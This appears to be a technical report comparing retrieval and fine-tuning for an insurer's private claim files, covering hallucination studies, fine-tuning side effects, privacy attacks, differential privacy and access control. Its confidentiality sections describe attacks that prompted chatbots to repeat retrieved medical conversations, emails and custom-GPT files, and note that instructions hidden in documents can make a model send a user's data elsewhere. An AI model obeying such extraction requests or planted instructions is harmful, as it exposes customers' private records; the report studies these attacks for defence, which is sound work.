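A model may also have learned something in training that contradicts the retrieved passage. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. They first asked each question without a document to see what the model would answer from its weights. Then they asked again with a document that gave either the right answer or one changed by a small or large amount.

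When the document was right and the models' own answer was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases. But they also adopted the document's error in 31% to 63% of cases where the document was wrong and their own answer was right. Claude Opus did so least often and GPT-3.5 most often.

Models were more likely to repeat a document's error when the error was plausible. For one use of the drug olanzapine, the maximum daily dose is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. Models were also more likely to use the document's answer when they had assigned a low probability to their own.

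For private records, the tendency to repeat retrieved text is mostly useful. A general model has learned nothing about claim 20417, so it will normally repeat what the file contains. But it is just as likely to repeat a typing error, and somebody can exploit this by planting a false sentence in the file.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether models follow their training or the supplied text when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the quality of the text that researchers supplied. When one study swapped a name in an existing passage, models kept the answer from their training 47% of the time. When another supplied fluent text written to support the false answer, models followed the text 96% of the time. The paper also reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7%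 when the prompt contained highly plausible text that contradicted that knowledge.

Facts that change over time may be an exception. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which supplied text had the least effect on models' answers about such facts. An insurance rule that appears in many versions on public websites could be such a fact.

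However, recent models seem to replace an old fact reliably when the right document is in the prompt. Hou and colleagues tested this, as well as fine-tuning, with their rewritten encyclopedia articles. They again counted the questions for which the old fact appeared in at least one of five answers. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it appeared for 98.5% of the questions without the article and for none with it. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, it appeared for 2.5% with the article in the prompt and for 8.9% when the model had to rely on a search to find it.

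These results suggest that a good model will usually use the April limit if the April clause is in its prompt. The greater danger is that it will follow a wrong document just as closely.

### Misread passages

A model can give a wrong answer even when it retrieves the right passage. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations in the Stanford study, although its search results often looked relevant. In one answer, the tool presented a company's announced policy as the court's decision. In another, it stated the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*.

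When a medical report in a claim file records that the patient "states that the pain began after the accident", a summary may present this as the doctor's finding. The summary would still cite the right file and passage, so only someone who read the cited sentence closely would notice the error.

### Tests of legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. From March to May 2024, they put the questions to three commercial tools that use retrieval and scored the answers by hand. They scored refusals and answers without citations as "incomplete".

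| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an overview on a legal research website. Retrieval therefore helped, but much less than the advertising suggested. The low rate for Ask Practical Law AI is misleading because the tool left most questions unanswered or without citations, and nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations.

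LexisNexis's chief product officer disputed the results in *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, by the legal news service Law360, saying that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate. The researchers deliberately included difficult questions and do not present their figures as error rates for everyday use. beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the products have also changed since 2024. It also reports that in April 2026 an American appeals court found errors in a brief that somebody had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with Westlaw's CoCounsel. This shows that errors still occur, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often.

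The evaluation company Vals AI tested tools from July 2025. According to LLRX's summary, specialist legal tools scored 78% to 81%, ChatGPT with web search 80%, and human lawyers 69%. The questions differed from Stanford's, so the scores cannot show how much the products have improved.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, combined two search methods with four models, asked the resulting systems 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code, and split every answer into separate claims. The best combination, keyword search with GPT-5, gave at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 20% of its answers on data protection and 8% on the civil code. The worst systems, which used a Llama model with 8 billion weights, did so in nearly half of their answers.

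The two figures for GPT-5 differ mainly because of the length of the answers. If each claim has a probability c of being flawed, an answer with m claims contains at least one flaw with probability

1 − (1 − c)^m.

On data protection, 1.5% of GPT-5's claims were flawed and its answers averaged 17.9 claims, so the formula gives 24% as the share of flawed answers. On the civil code, 1.2% of its claims were flawed and its answers averaged 7.5 claims, so the formula gives 9%. Both results are close to the measured rates. An insurer can therefore reduce the share of flawed answers by asking for short ones, which are also quicker to check.

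Questions that contain a mistake are another weak point. If a handler asks how to pay a claim "under the 60-day limit" and no such limit exists, the system should say so. Das and colleagues found high hallucination rates on these questions. Magesh and colleagues instead found that legal tools scored highest on them, but they used only 22 such questions and counted a refusal as correct if the tool mentioned that it had found no relevant source.

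The models have improved, but even GPT-5 with retrieval makes errors that a handler would see every day. These tests did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

### Errors that fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on private facts can make a model less reliable about facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were new to it. The model learned new facts much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge, and its tendency to hallucinate rose roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it learned.

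Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage because the model had learned few of the new facts by then. Early stopping is therefore useful if the insurer wants to teach the model a letter style, but not if it wants to teach the model the contents of its claim files.

Later work confirmed the effect and narrowed down its cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that the errors depend on similarity between new and known information. After a model learned that the invented city Bergadena was in Greece, it made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented place had a code such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead of a name, training caused no such errors, even with many new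 facts.

This suggests that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. If fine-tuning simply taught the model a habit of guessing, the codes should have caused errors too. Claim files are full of ordinary names of people, streets and garages, so they probably resemble the harmful case.

The same paper tested two remedies. Self-distillation, which limits drift in the model's outputs much as GRIN's penalty does, allowed the model to learn the new facts while keeping the old ones. Freezing some of the weights also protected old facts, but the model failed to learn the new ones. The harm Gekhman and colleagues found therefore applies to ordinary fine-tuning, and careful training can avoid much of it. Their result is also consistent with the high scores that Han and colleagues achieved with large amounts of synthetic text, because those scores measured what the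 model had learned about the training documents, whereas this damage affects other knowledge.

Models can also repeat an old fact after it has been revised. In Hou and colleagues' test, the old fact reappeared for 24% of the questions after GRIN training and for up to 47% after other kinds of fine-tuning, compared with 8.9% for retrieval. A model with no further training also has outdated facts about anything that changes after its training data ends. LLRX reports that OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine in a law exam, although the Supreme Court had overruled it a month after the model's training data ended.

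A fine-tuned model without retrieval gives the handler no passage to check. It can write "see clause 7", but it generates those words without looking anything up. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with citations that an AI system had invented. The handler can't judge an answer by its tone either. LLRX cites a study of models from 2023 that found no relationship between how confident an answer sounded and whether it was right.

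### Finding and repairing an error

If a retrieval system keeps a log, the insurer can look up which passages were in the prompt when the system gave a wrong answer. If the March clause was among them, someone can delete the March file, update the index and ask the question again, all of which may take minutes. Magesh and colleagues could identify likely causes even in commercial products, because the tools displayed the documents they retrieved.

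A fine-tuned model has no comparable log, so the insurer can only test it by asking many questions, in several wordings, and comparing the answers with the manual.

| Error | How to find it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed a passage | The log lacks the passage | Change the chunks or the search |
| The passage is wrong or outdated | Compare the logged passage with the current manual | Replace the file and update the index |
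| The model misread the passage | Compare the answer with the passage | Change the instructions or the model |
| The model learned a wrong or outdated fact | Ask test questions | Retrain or edit the weights |
| Training damaged other knowledge | Test unrelated subjects before and after | Restore the earlier weights and train differently |

Some false answers are hard to fix even with retrieval. Correcting a file does not stop a model from misreading clauses, and a change to the search that fixes the answer to one question may worsen the answer to another.

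Knowledge editing tries to change one fact in the weights without a full training run. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination research, describes a method called AlphaEdit. Let W be a matrix of weights, and let the columns of K be the internal signals for knowledge that should stay the same. The editor looks for a change Δ that corrects the fact but satisfies

ΔK = 0, so that (W + Δ)K = WK.

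In the earlier two-weight model, ordinary training on the burst-pipe prompt also raised the bicycle score. The bicycle prompt does not use the second weight, so an editor can protect the bicycle score by adding 0.2 to that weight only. The burst-pipe score rises from 1.0 to 1.2, as before, and the bicycle score stays at 0.5.

In a real model, the protection covers only the knowledge that somebody included in K. The insurer would also have to test whether the model uses the corrected limit when questions are worded differently and when it draws conclusions that depend on the limit. For a single urgent correction, putting the new clause in the prompt would be simpler, which means using retrieval to repair a fine-tuned model.

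### Citations and false confidence

Perhaps the best argument for retrieval is that readers can check the sources, but this helps only if they do. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real citation that doesn't support the answer can be more dangerous than an invented one. Readers can detect an invented case immediately by searching for it, but to detect a misused one they have to read and understand it, then compare it with the claim.

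Court records suggest that many people skip this step. Demir cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933, or 42%, someone cited a real source for a claim it did not support. In one case from October 2026, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

These cases do not prove that citations cause overconfidence. The tracker omits bad citations that people caught before filing, and many of the filings may have come from chatbots without a legal database. An experiment that LLRX describes is more favourable to retrieval. Among 127 law students, those who used a retrieval-based legal tool made about as many hallucination errors as those who used no AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which had no retrieval, made more. The experiment did not test whether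 the students would have noticed a wrong citation.

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 extracts from legal briefs and had models look for them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged errors that were real, was only 55.0%. If both figures refer to the same set of citations, only about 41% of the errors it flagged were real. It took an average of 15 steps per extract. Demir found that accepting an answer only when two different kinds of model agreed halved the number of wrong citations but sent more questions to a person.

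The insurer can make checking easier by showing the quoted clause and its dates next to each answer, so the handler doesn't have to open another document. It can also include a few answers with deliberately wrong citations in training exercises and count how many the handlers catch.

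## Confidentiality: how private records can leak

Showing the quoted passage next to an answer helps a claims handler check the answer, but it also reveals text from the insurer's records. If the passage comes from a medical report, whoever asked the question can read part of that report.

### The argument that data outside the weights cannot leak

The common view of retrieval implies that nobody can get the claim files out by questioning the model, because they never enter the weights.

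This argument leaves out the prompt. Models easily copy text from their prompts, and the system depends on this, because the handler wants the 45-day limit exactly as it appears in the manual. Anything the search retrieves can therefore appear in the answer.

A weaker version of the argument does hold, because a record that the search passes over cannot leak through that answer.

Records can leak in three ways:

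| Leak | What somebody learns | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The text of a record | A stranger gets a customer's bank details from the chatbot |
| Membership inference | That a record is in the store or the training data | An employer finds out that an employee has made an injury claim |
| Supplier exposure | Whatever the supplier receives | An intruder copies prompts from the supplier's servers |

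Extraction and membership inference work through the system's outputs, but supplier exposure can happen even if those outputs reveal nothing private.

### Extraction from a retrieval store

In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether an attacker could extract text from two document stores. One held 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and the other 500,000 emails from employees of the energy company Enron. The attacker could only send questions and read answers. Each question contained words on a subject, to steer the search, and a request to repeat the retrieved text. The search returned two documents per question.

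They sent 250 questions to each system, asking about particular diseases in one case and looking for contact details in the other.

| Model | Medical conversations about the chosen disease | Personal details from emails |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | 89 | 107 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion weights | 41 | 256 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 148 | 205 |

All three models leaked data despite their safety training. The attack also worked without a target. When the researchers used random web text as the subject, GPT-3.5 Turbo copied passages from the emails word for word in response to 116 of 250 questions.

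The top-k cut-off limits how much text one question can release. At GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of 148 conversations per 250 questions, copying the insurer's 40,000 claim files would take at least 67,000 questions, and probably far more because the search would keep returning the same files. A limit on questions per user would hinder mass copying but do little to stop someone who wants only a neighbour's file.

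In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked 25 customised GPTs, which are chatbots that people build on OpenAI's commercial service, often from their own files. All 25 leaked text from their stores after at most two questions. With 100 questions, the researchers recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1.57-million-word collection (about 47,000 words). A larger store makes it harder to copy everything, but it did not reduce the amount of text that leaked.

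These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current products. Suppliers can train models to decline obvious requests to repeat their prompts, but an attacker can ask in less obvious ways, and a model that quotes sources for handlers must still be able to copy retrieved text.

Zeng and colleagues also tried several defences. Reranking had almost no effect. Summarising each passage before it reached the main model roughly halved the leakage from untargeted questions, but it hardly helped against targeted ones, and the number of personal details leaked from the emails rose. A summary keeps whatever is relevant to the question, which in a targeted attack is the private information. Requiring a minimum similarity between question and document reduced leakage, but setting the minimum too high made the answers worse.

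These defences can't distinguish legitimate questions from illegitimate ones, because a handler working on a claim and a colleague snooping on the same customer may type identical words. The system therefore has to check the user's permissions before it searches. Even then, instructions hidden in a document may cause the model to send an authorised user's data elsewhere.

### What retrieval does to leaks from the original training data

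The model's original training data may also contain personal information. Zeng and colleagues tested whether retrieval affects leaks of this information. They used GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, whose training data included the Enron emails. They sent it 5,000 prompts designed to bring out contact details, first without retrieval and then with three stores.

| Store | From training: email addresses | From training: phone numbers | From training: links | From the store: all three kinds |
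|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 27 | 34 | – |
| Medical conversations | 2 | 1 | 15 | 3 |
| Wikipedia text | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Other emails | 4 | 17 | 21 | 151 |

Retrieval greatly reduced leaks of email addresses from the training data. Adding random characters to the prompt reduced the number of leaks only to 62, so the longer prompt explains only part of the effect. An instruction to protect privacy did not reduce leaks. The researchers think the model relies less on its training when it has other text to work from.

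The last row is closest to an insurer with a store full of contact details. The total number of email addresses fell from 245 to 24, but phone numbers rose from 27 to 82 and links from 34 to 87, because the model repeated ones from the store. The insurer's customers gain little from the protection, since their claim files were never in the original training data, yet they bear the new risk that the model will repeat their details from the store.

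### Membership inference against a store

A system can reveal that it holds a document without quoting it. In *Riddle Me This!* (2025), Naseh, Peng and colleagues assume that the attacker already has a copy of the document. The attacker asks the system roughly 30 ordinary questions that can be answered only with that document. If many of the answers are correct, the document is probably in the store.

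Suppose an employer has an employee's hospital letter and can use the insurer's customer chatbot. If the chatbot correctly answers questions about details in the letter, the employer can infer that the employee has made a claim.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% on documents outside the store, the attack found about twice as many stored documents as earlier attacks did, at less than two cents per document. Its questions look normal, so they are hard to filter. Simple detectors flagged the prompts of earlier attacks up to 76 times as often.

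This leak occurs because the system answers more accurately when it has the document, which is also the reason for having a store. The insurer can prevent the leak only by denying people access to records they have no right to use, or by making answers depend less on any one record.

### Text recovered from embeddings

Somebody who steals the index may get only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that look meaningless but are not encrypted. Anyone who can run the same embedding model can test guesses about the original text against a stolen embedding, without a secret key.

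In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to reconstruct text from its embedding. The model guesses the text, computes the embedding of its guess, compares it with the target embedding and corrects the guess, repeating these steps many times. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes.

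Most chunks are longer than 32 tokens, and longer text is harder to recover exactly. But an attacker may need only a name and a diagnosis, so the insurer should protect the index and its backups as strictly as the claim files.

### Extraction from a fine-tuned model

A fine-tuned model used without retrieval has no passages to copy, so an attacker has to recover private text from its weights. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured how often a secret must occur in the training data before an attacker can recover it.

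They used LoRA to fine-tune four small open models on 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and listing the personal details in a text. They added 800 test secrets to the training data, each an email address or phone number with the text that preceded it. Each secret occurred 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. After three passes over the data, they gave each model the preceding text and checked whether its output contained the secret. They ran the experiment three times and averaged the results.

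| Occurrences | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | VaultGemma 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 46.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 64.4% | 88.1% | 1.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 94.7% | 94.0% | 7.7% | 6.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.7% | 45.8% |

Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 revealed more than half of the secrets that occurred ten times. Gemma 3 reached that level only at 50 occurrences, and VaultGemma never did. VaultGemma's developers had used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record, in its original training.

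The table compares different secrets at each frequency. To check whether repetition was the cause, Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets at several frequencies. The share they could extract rose from zero at one occurrence to 36% at five and 98% at 50 occurrences.

These figures do not show how many times a secret can safely be repeated, because a model that looks safe with one set of training settings may leak heavily with another. In a second test, the researchers chose the settings that gave each model its best performance on the three tasks. Gemma 3 then revealed an average of 30% of the secrets that occurred only once, although this varied widely between runs. It revealed 94% of those that occurred ten times, and VaultGemma revealed 96%.

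The experiment made extraction easier because the training examples had the same format as the attacker's questions. A phone number would probably be harder to extract from a model trained on raw claim files. But all the models were small and trained with LoRA, and larger models or full fine-tuning may retain more of the training data.

In the main test, a phone number that occurred once in the fine-tuning data was almost impossible to extract, even for an attacker who knew the preceding text. In an unprotected retrieval store, the same number can leak when a search finds the file containing it. Fine-tuning can therefore leak less than retrieval for details that occur only once, although it is usually thought to leak more.

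But a model that can't reproduce the number for an attacker normally can't reproduce it for a claims handler either. The training methods that came closest to retrieval in accuracy, or beat it, used many restatements of each document. An insurer that used these methods on its claim files would train the model to recall customers' details on request. The accuracy experiments did not measure extraction, so it is unclear whether a restatement adds as much risk as an exact copy.

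### Membership inference after fine-tuning

An attacker may be able to detect that a record was in the training data even if the model never reproduces it, because training raises the probability the model assigns to the record's tokens.

The attack in Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, is called EZ-MIA. It looks only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict correctly. At the other tokens, the original model was usually confident already, so training changed little. For each wrongly predicted token t, the attack calculates how much fine-tuning changed the log-probability of the correct token:

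sₜ = log p(correct token; θ′) − log p(correct token; θ).

The score is the sum of the increases divided by the sum of the decreases, ignoring minus signs. If the changes are +0.6, +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the score is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Records from the training data tend to have high scores.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models for three passes on 10,000 news texts, then tested the attack on these texts and on 10,000 similar ones that were not in the training data. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the outside texts as training data.

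| Model | Detected after full fine-tuning | Detected after LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Suppose an attacker tests 1,000 records from the training data (members) and 1,000 others (non-members) on the smallest model. After full fine-tuning, the attack flags 826 members and 10 non-members, so 99% of the flagged records are members. After LoRA, it flags 15 members and 10 non-members, so 60% of the flagged records are members, only slightly more than the 50% expected from picking at random.

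Members are usually a much smaller share of the records an attacker might test. With 1,000 members among 100,000 records, there would be 990 false alarms. After full fine-tuning, 45% of the flagged records would be members, far above the 1% expected by chance. After LoRA, only 1.5% would be members.

LoRA's protection is weaker for larger models and also depends on the data. On another collection of news texts, the attack detected 46.7% of members after Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA. Larger training sets also weaken the attack. Its AUC against a LoRA-trained model with 1.5 billion weights fell from 0.87 to 0.72 as the number of training texts rose from 10,000 to 250,000. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

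*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the low LoRA figures. It warns that LoRA gives a misleading impression of safety, and reports an AUC of up to 0.775 for Llama 2 after three passes over medical exam questions. The same attack reached only 0.689 when it didn't compare each record's score with its score under the original model. After ten passes, the best attacks came close to 1.0.

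The two papers' results are more consistent than they appear, because the papers emphasise different measures. In one of the EZ-MIA tests on a LoRA-trained Llama 2, the attack had an AUC of 0.771, almost the same as Ran and colleagues' figure, but detected only 9.4% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. Models trained with LoRA can therefore show clear signs of membership across many records, though it is often hard to be sure about a particular one. For confidentiality, an insurer should prefer LoRA to full fine-tuning, use few passes over the data and test the resulting model. Ran and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off part of the trained network at each training step, made the attacks less accurate with little loss of performance.

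These attacks require more access than a chat window provides. EZ-MIA requires the probabilities of chosen tokens and access to the original model or a similar one, while *LoRA-Leak* assumes full access to the fine-tuned model. A curious employee at the insurer would normally have neither kind of access, but an engineer at the supplier might have both. Anyone who obtained a copy of the adapter and could download the original model would also have both.

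Membership tests cannot replace extraction tests. Noor and colleagues used another membership attack, which distinguished members from non-members with an AUC above 0.96 for several models. When they used its scores to predict which members they could extract, the AUC was 0.54, close to chance. To find out whether a customer's bank details can leak, the insurer has to try to extract them.

### Differential privacy

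Differential privacy sets a limit on leakage that holds for every possible attack on the output, including unknown ones. Let M be a procedure with some randomness, such as a training run. Let D and D′ be two datasets that are the same except that one contains a record the other lacks. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The smaller ε is, the less any record can affect the output. The term δ is a small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

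DP-SGD, the usual method for differentially private training, modifies the ordinary training step. It first clips each example's gradient, shortening it if it exceeds a set length, so that no example can move the weights too far. It then adds random noise to hide the influence of any one example.

Noor and colleagues trained all four models this way with ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. They extracted none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those that occurred 50 times. Sampling ten random answers per secret did not recover any either. Clipping without noise was unreliable. It cut the extraction rate for secrets that occurred ten times from 64.4% to 2.2% in Llama 3.2, but raised the rate for those that occurred 50 times from 61.7% to 83.3% in Gemma 3.

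The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests, because e⁵ ≈ 148. An output can be up to 148 times as likely with a record as without it. For membership inference at 1% false alarms, the inequality allows an attacker to detect as many as

1 − (1 − 0.01 − δ) / e⁵ ≈ 99.3%

of members. With ε = 1, the limit would be 2.7%. The attacks that Noor and colleagues tried did little better than chance at ε = 5, but the mathematics does not rule out a far better one.

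The guarantee against extraction is stronger if the secret is hard to guess. Suppose an attack on a model trained without a customer's file has a one-in-ten-million chance of producing the customer's phone number. Adding the file to the training data can raise that chance to at most 248 in ten million (148 plus 100 for δ), or about one in 40,000. So an ε that gives almost no guarantee about membership can still give a useful one about extraction.

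That calculation assumes that the number occurs in one training example. For k examples, the standard extension multiplies ε by k and increases δ to

δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

With these settings, δ exceeds 1 at four occurrences, so the extended guarantee provides no protection. The experiments produced no extraction at 50 occurrences, but the formula does not explain that result. An insurer whose customers each appear in many documents would need to treat each customer's documents as a single record, which usually requires more noise.

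Noise also makes the models less accurate. On the test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama 3.2's accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54.1% to 32.4%, about what random guessing among the three possible answers would give. Gemma 2's fell from 86.5% to 73.8%. With settings chosen for each model, Gemma 2 lost less accuracy, falling from 87.2% to 79.2%, but Llama 3.2 lost about as much as before.

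The limit applies to authorised users as well as attackers, which is its biggest drawback for the insurer. Suppose a model trained without claim 20417 has a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing the exact sum paid. If the claim is a single record and ε = 5, a model trained with differential privacy on data that includes the claim has at most about a 1.5% chance of giving the right sum. Differential privacy is therefore suitable for teaching a model patterns that many files share, such as the style of a claims letter, but not facts that only one file contains.

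### Spending the privacy budget once or with every question

The total ε that an organisation is willing to accept is called its privacy budget. Fine-tuning uses this budget during training. Afterwards, the answers depend on the records only through θ′, so users can ask any number of questions without using more of it. Each retraining on the same files adds to the total. Adding the limits for twelve monthly runs with ε = 5 gives 60. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but it still grows with each run.

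Retrieval uses the records again for every question. If question i has a limit of εᵢ, the total after T questions is at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T.

Dividing a privacy budget of 10 equally among 500 questions leaves 0.02 for each. Since e^0.02 ≈ 1.02, a record could change the probability of an answer by only about 2%, which is far too little for the model to quote the record.

*Privacy-Preserving Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Differential Privacy* (Koga, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes a system that uses less of the privacy budget within each answer. It divides the retrieved documents among several runs of the model, each of which votes for the next token, and adds noise to the vote counts before choosing the winner. If 30 runs each receive a different document, changing one document can change only one vote. The system uses the budget only on tokens that need the private documents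 and generates the rest without them. With ε of about 10, it was more accurate than a model without retrieval.

*Private-RAG* (2025) extends the idea to many questions by giving each document its own privacy budget. A question uses up budget only for the documents it draws on, so a claim file that nobody searches for keeps its full budget. A popular document uses up its budget sooner and is then left out of later answers. The method answered hundreds of questions usefully with an ε of about 10.

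That is progress, but a busy claims department could ask hundreds of questions in a morning. The guarantee is also loose, since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000. And voting removes the information that handlers need most often. If the sum paid on claim 20417 appears in only one of 30 documents, it gets one vote, and the noise hides it. Private retrieval could work for questions such as which repairs usually cause delays, because many files support the same answer.

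The insurer's manual does not need this protection because it contains no customer details. For individual claim files, neither private fine-tuning nor private retrieval can give handlers exact facts under a strong privacy guarantee, so the insurer must rely mainly on controlling who can access each file.

### What suppliers can see

Applying differential privacy to answers does not hide the records from the company that runs the model, because that company receives the retrieved passages in readable form. Many of these companies offer zero data retention, a commitment not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them, but customers can rarely check whether they keep it.

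Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that the security company Dragos tested such promises by putting traceable secrets in two million prompts. It found that three AI providers had been breached and that retention settings had been ignored. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, the study ran from July to November 2026, and the secrets included links, passwords and access keys for Amazon's cloud service that existed nowhere else. When somebody used one, the researchers could tell which prompt it came from.

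None of the three providers knew about its breach until Dragos contacted it, and the earliest breach dated from mid-July. McDaniel (2026), writing for a company that sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, adds in *Dragos Canary Study* that the researchers traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model. Attackers tested some of the stolen keys within hours.

Many prompts passed through more than one company. A router forwards a customer's request to one of several companies that run models, and that company may pass it on again. Each company on the route can read the whole prompt and answer, but a retention setting may bind only the first. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a summary on the news site anoni.net, describes a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the request and can read and keep the prompt. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had been marked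 for zero retention.

Some of the exposure came from suppliers' own software. The same summary reports that one Chinese AI laboratory's systems extracted links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. Separately, the Chinese company MiniMax said its security monitoring had recorded links from some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. It switched off the system on the affected routes and deleted the links. It found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

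OpenRouter, a large router, responded within days. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, which are access points for particular models. Some of these withdrawals were precautionary. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

The study does not show what share of all AI suppliers leak data, because routers and resellers add companies that a direct customer would avoid. It could also have missed leaks, because bait reveals a theft only if somebody uses it. A thief who wanted medical reports and ignored the access keys would have gone unnoticed.

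How much an intruder could copy depends on what the supplier holds. If the supplier runs only the language model for a retrieval system, an intruder with a month's access can copy that month's prompts, but not files that nobody asked about. If the supplier holds the index or a training file, the intruder may reach the whole collection. The Dragos study covered only prompts, so it provides no evidence on how well suppliers protect training files.

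The insurer can reduce the number of companies involved by contracting directly with the one that runs the model. Dragos considers this the least exposed way to use an outside model, though a breach there would still expose the data. Running the model on the insurer's own machines removes the outside supplier. The cheapest complete machine in Dragos's examples costs $6,950, but Dragos thinks only the most sensitive work justifies this for most teams.

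The insurer can also set bait of its own by adding an invented claim file to its store or training data. The file would contain an email address that appears nowhere else, so the insurer could treat any message to that address as a sign of a leak.

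## Permissions and deletion

To control its private records, the insurer has to decide who may read each one, and it has to be able to remove one.

A system enforces permissions if the records a user may not read make no difference to the answers that user gets. For example, if a claims employee may not read salary records, and the personnel department changed every salary, the employee would still get each possible answer to the same question with the same probability as before. A system satisfies deletion if, once the insurer has removed a record, the system answers as it would if the insurer had built it without that record.

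In the examples below, a claims employee asks what the head of the department earns, and a customer asks the insurer to erase her data years after it paid her claim, number 20417.

### Filters before and after the search

A retrieval system can apply permissions at three points. It can search only the records the user may read and retrieve the top k chunks from those. It can retrieve the top k chunks from all records and then drop any the user may not read. Or it can put the top k chunks into the prompt unfiltered and tell the model what to withhold.

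A permission filter is ordinary software that compares the user's groups with a label on each chunk, so it gives the same result however the user words the question. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate between the assistant and the store that never reads the question, and argues that a language model can't be trusted to decide who should receive a document. Telling the model not to reveal a salary only adds text to a prompt that also contains the salary, so the model may still repeat it.

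Filtering before the search is safer than filtering after it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems. In one test it cites, filtering after the search still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. The figure seems to count text that left the store, not text that a user saw, but a fault in the filter would pass that text straight to the model. In another test, a filter inside the database cut leaks between organisations sharing the database from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

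Late filtering also makes answers worse, because restricted chunks take up places in the top k. If an employee is allowed to read a tenth of the chunks and permission is unrelated to ranking, an average of two of the top 20 chunks remain after filtering, and there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none do.

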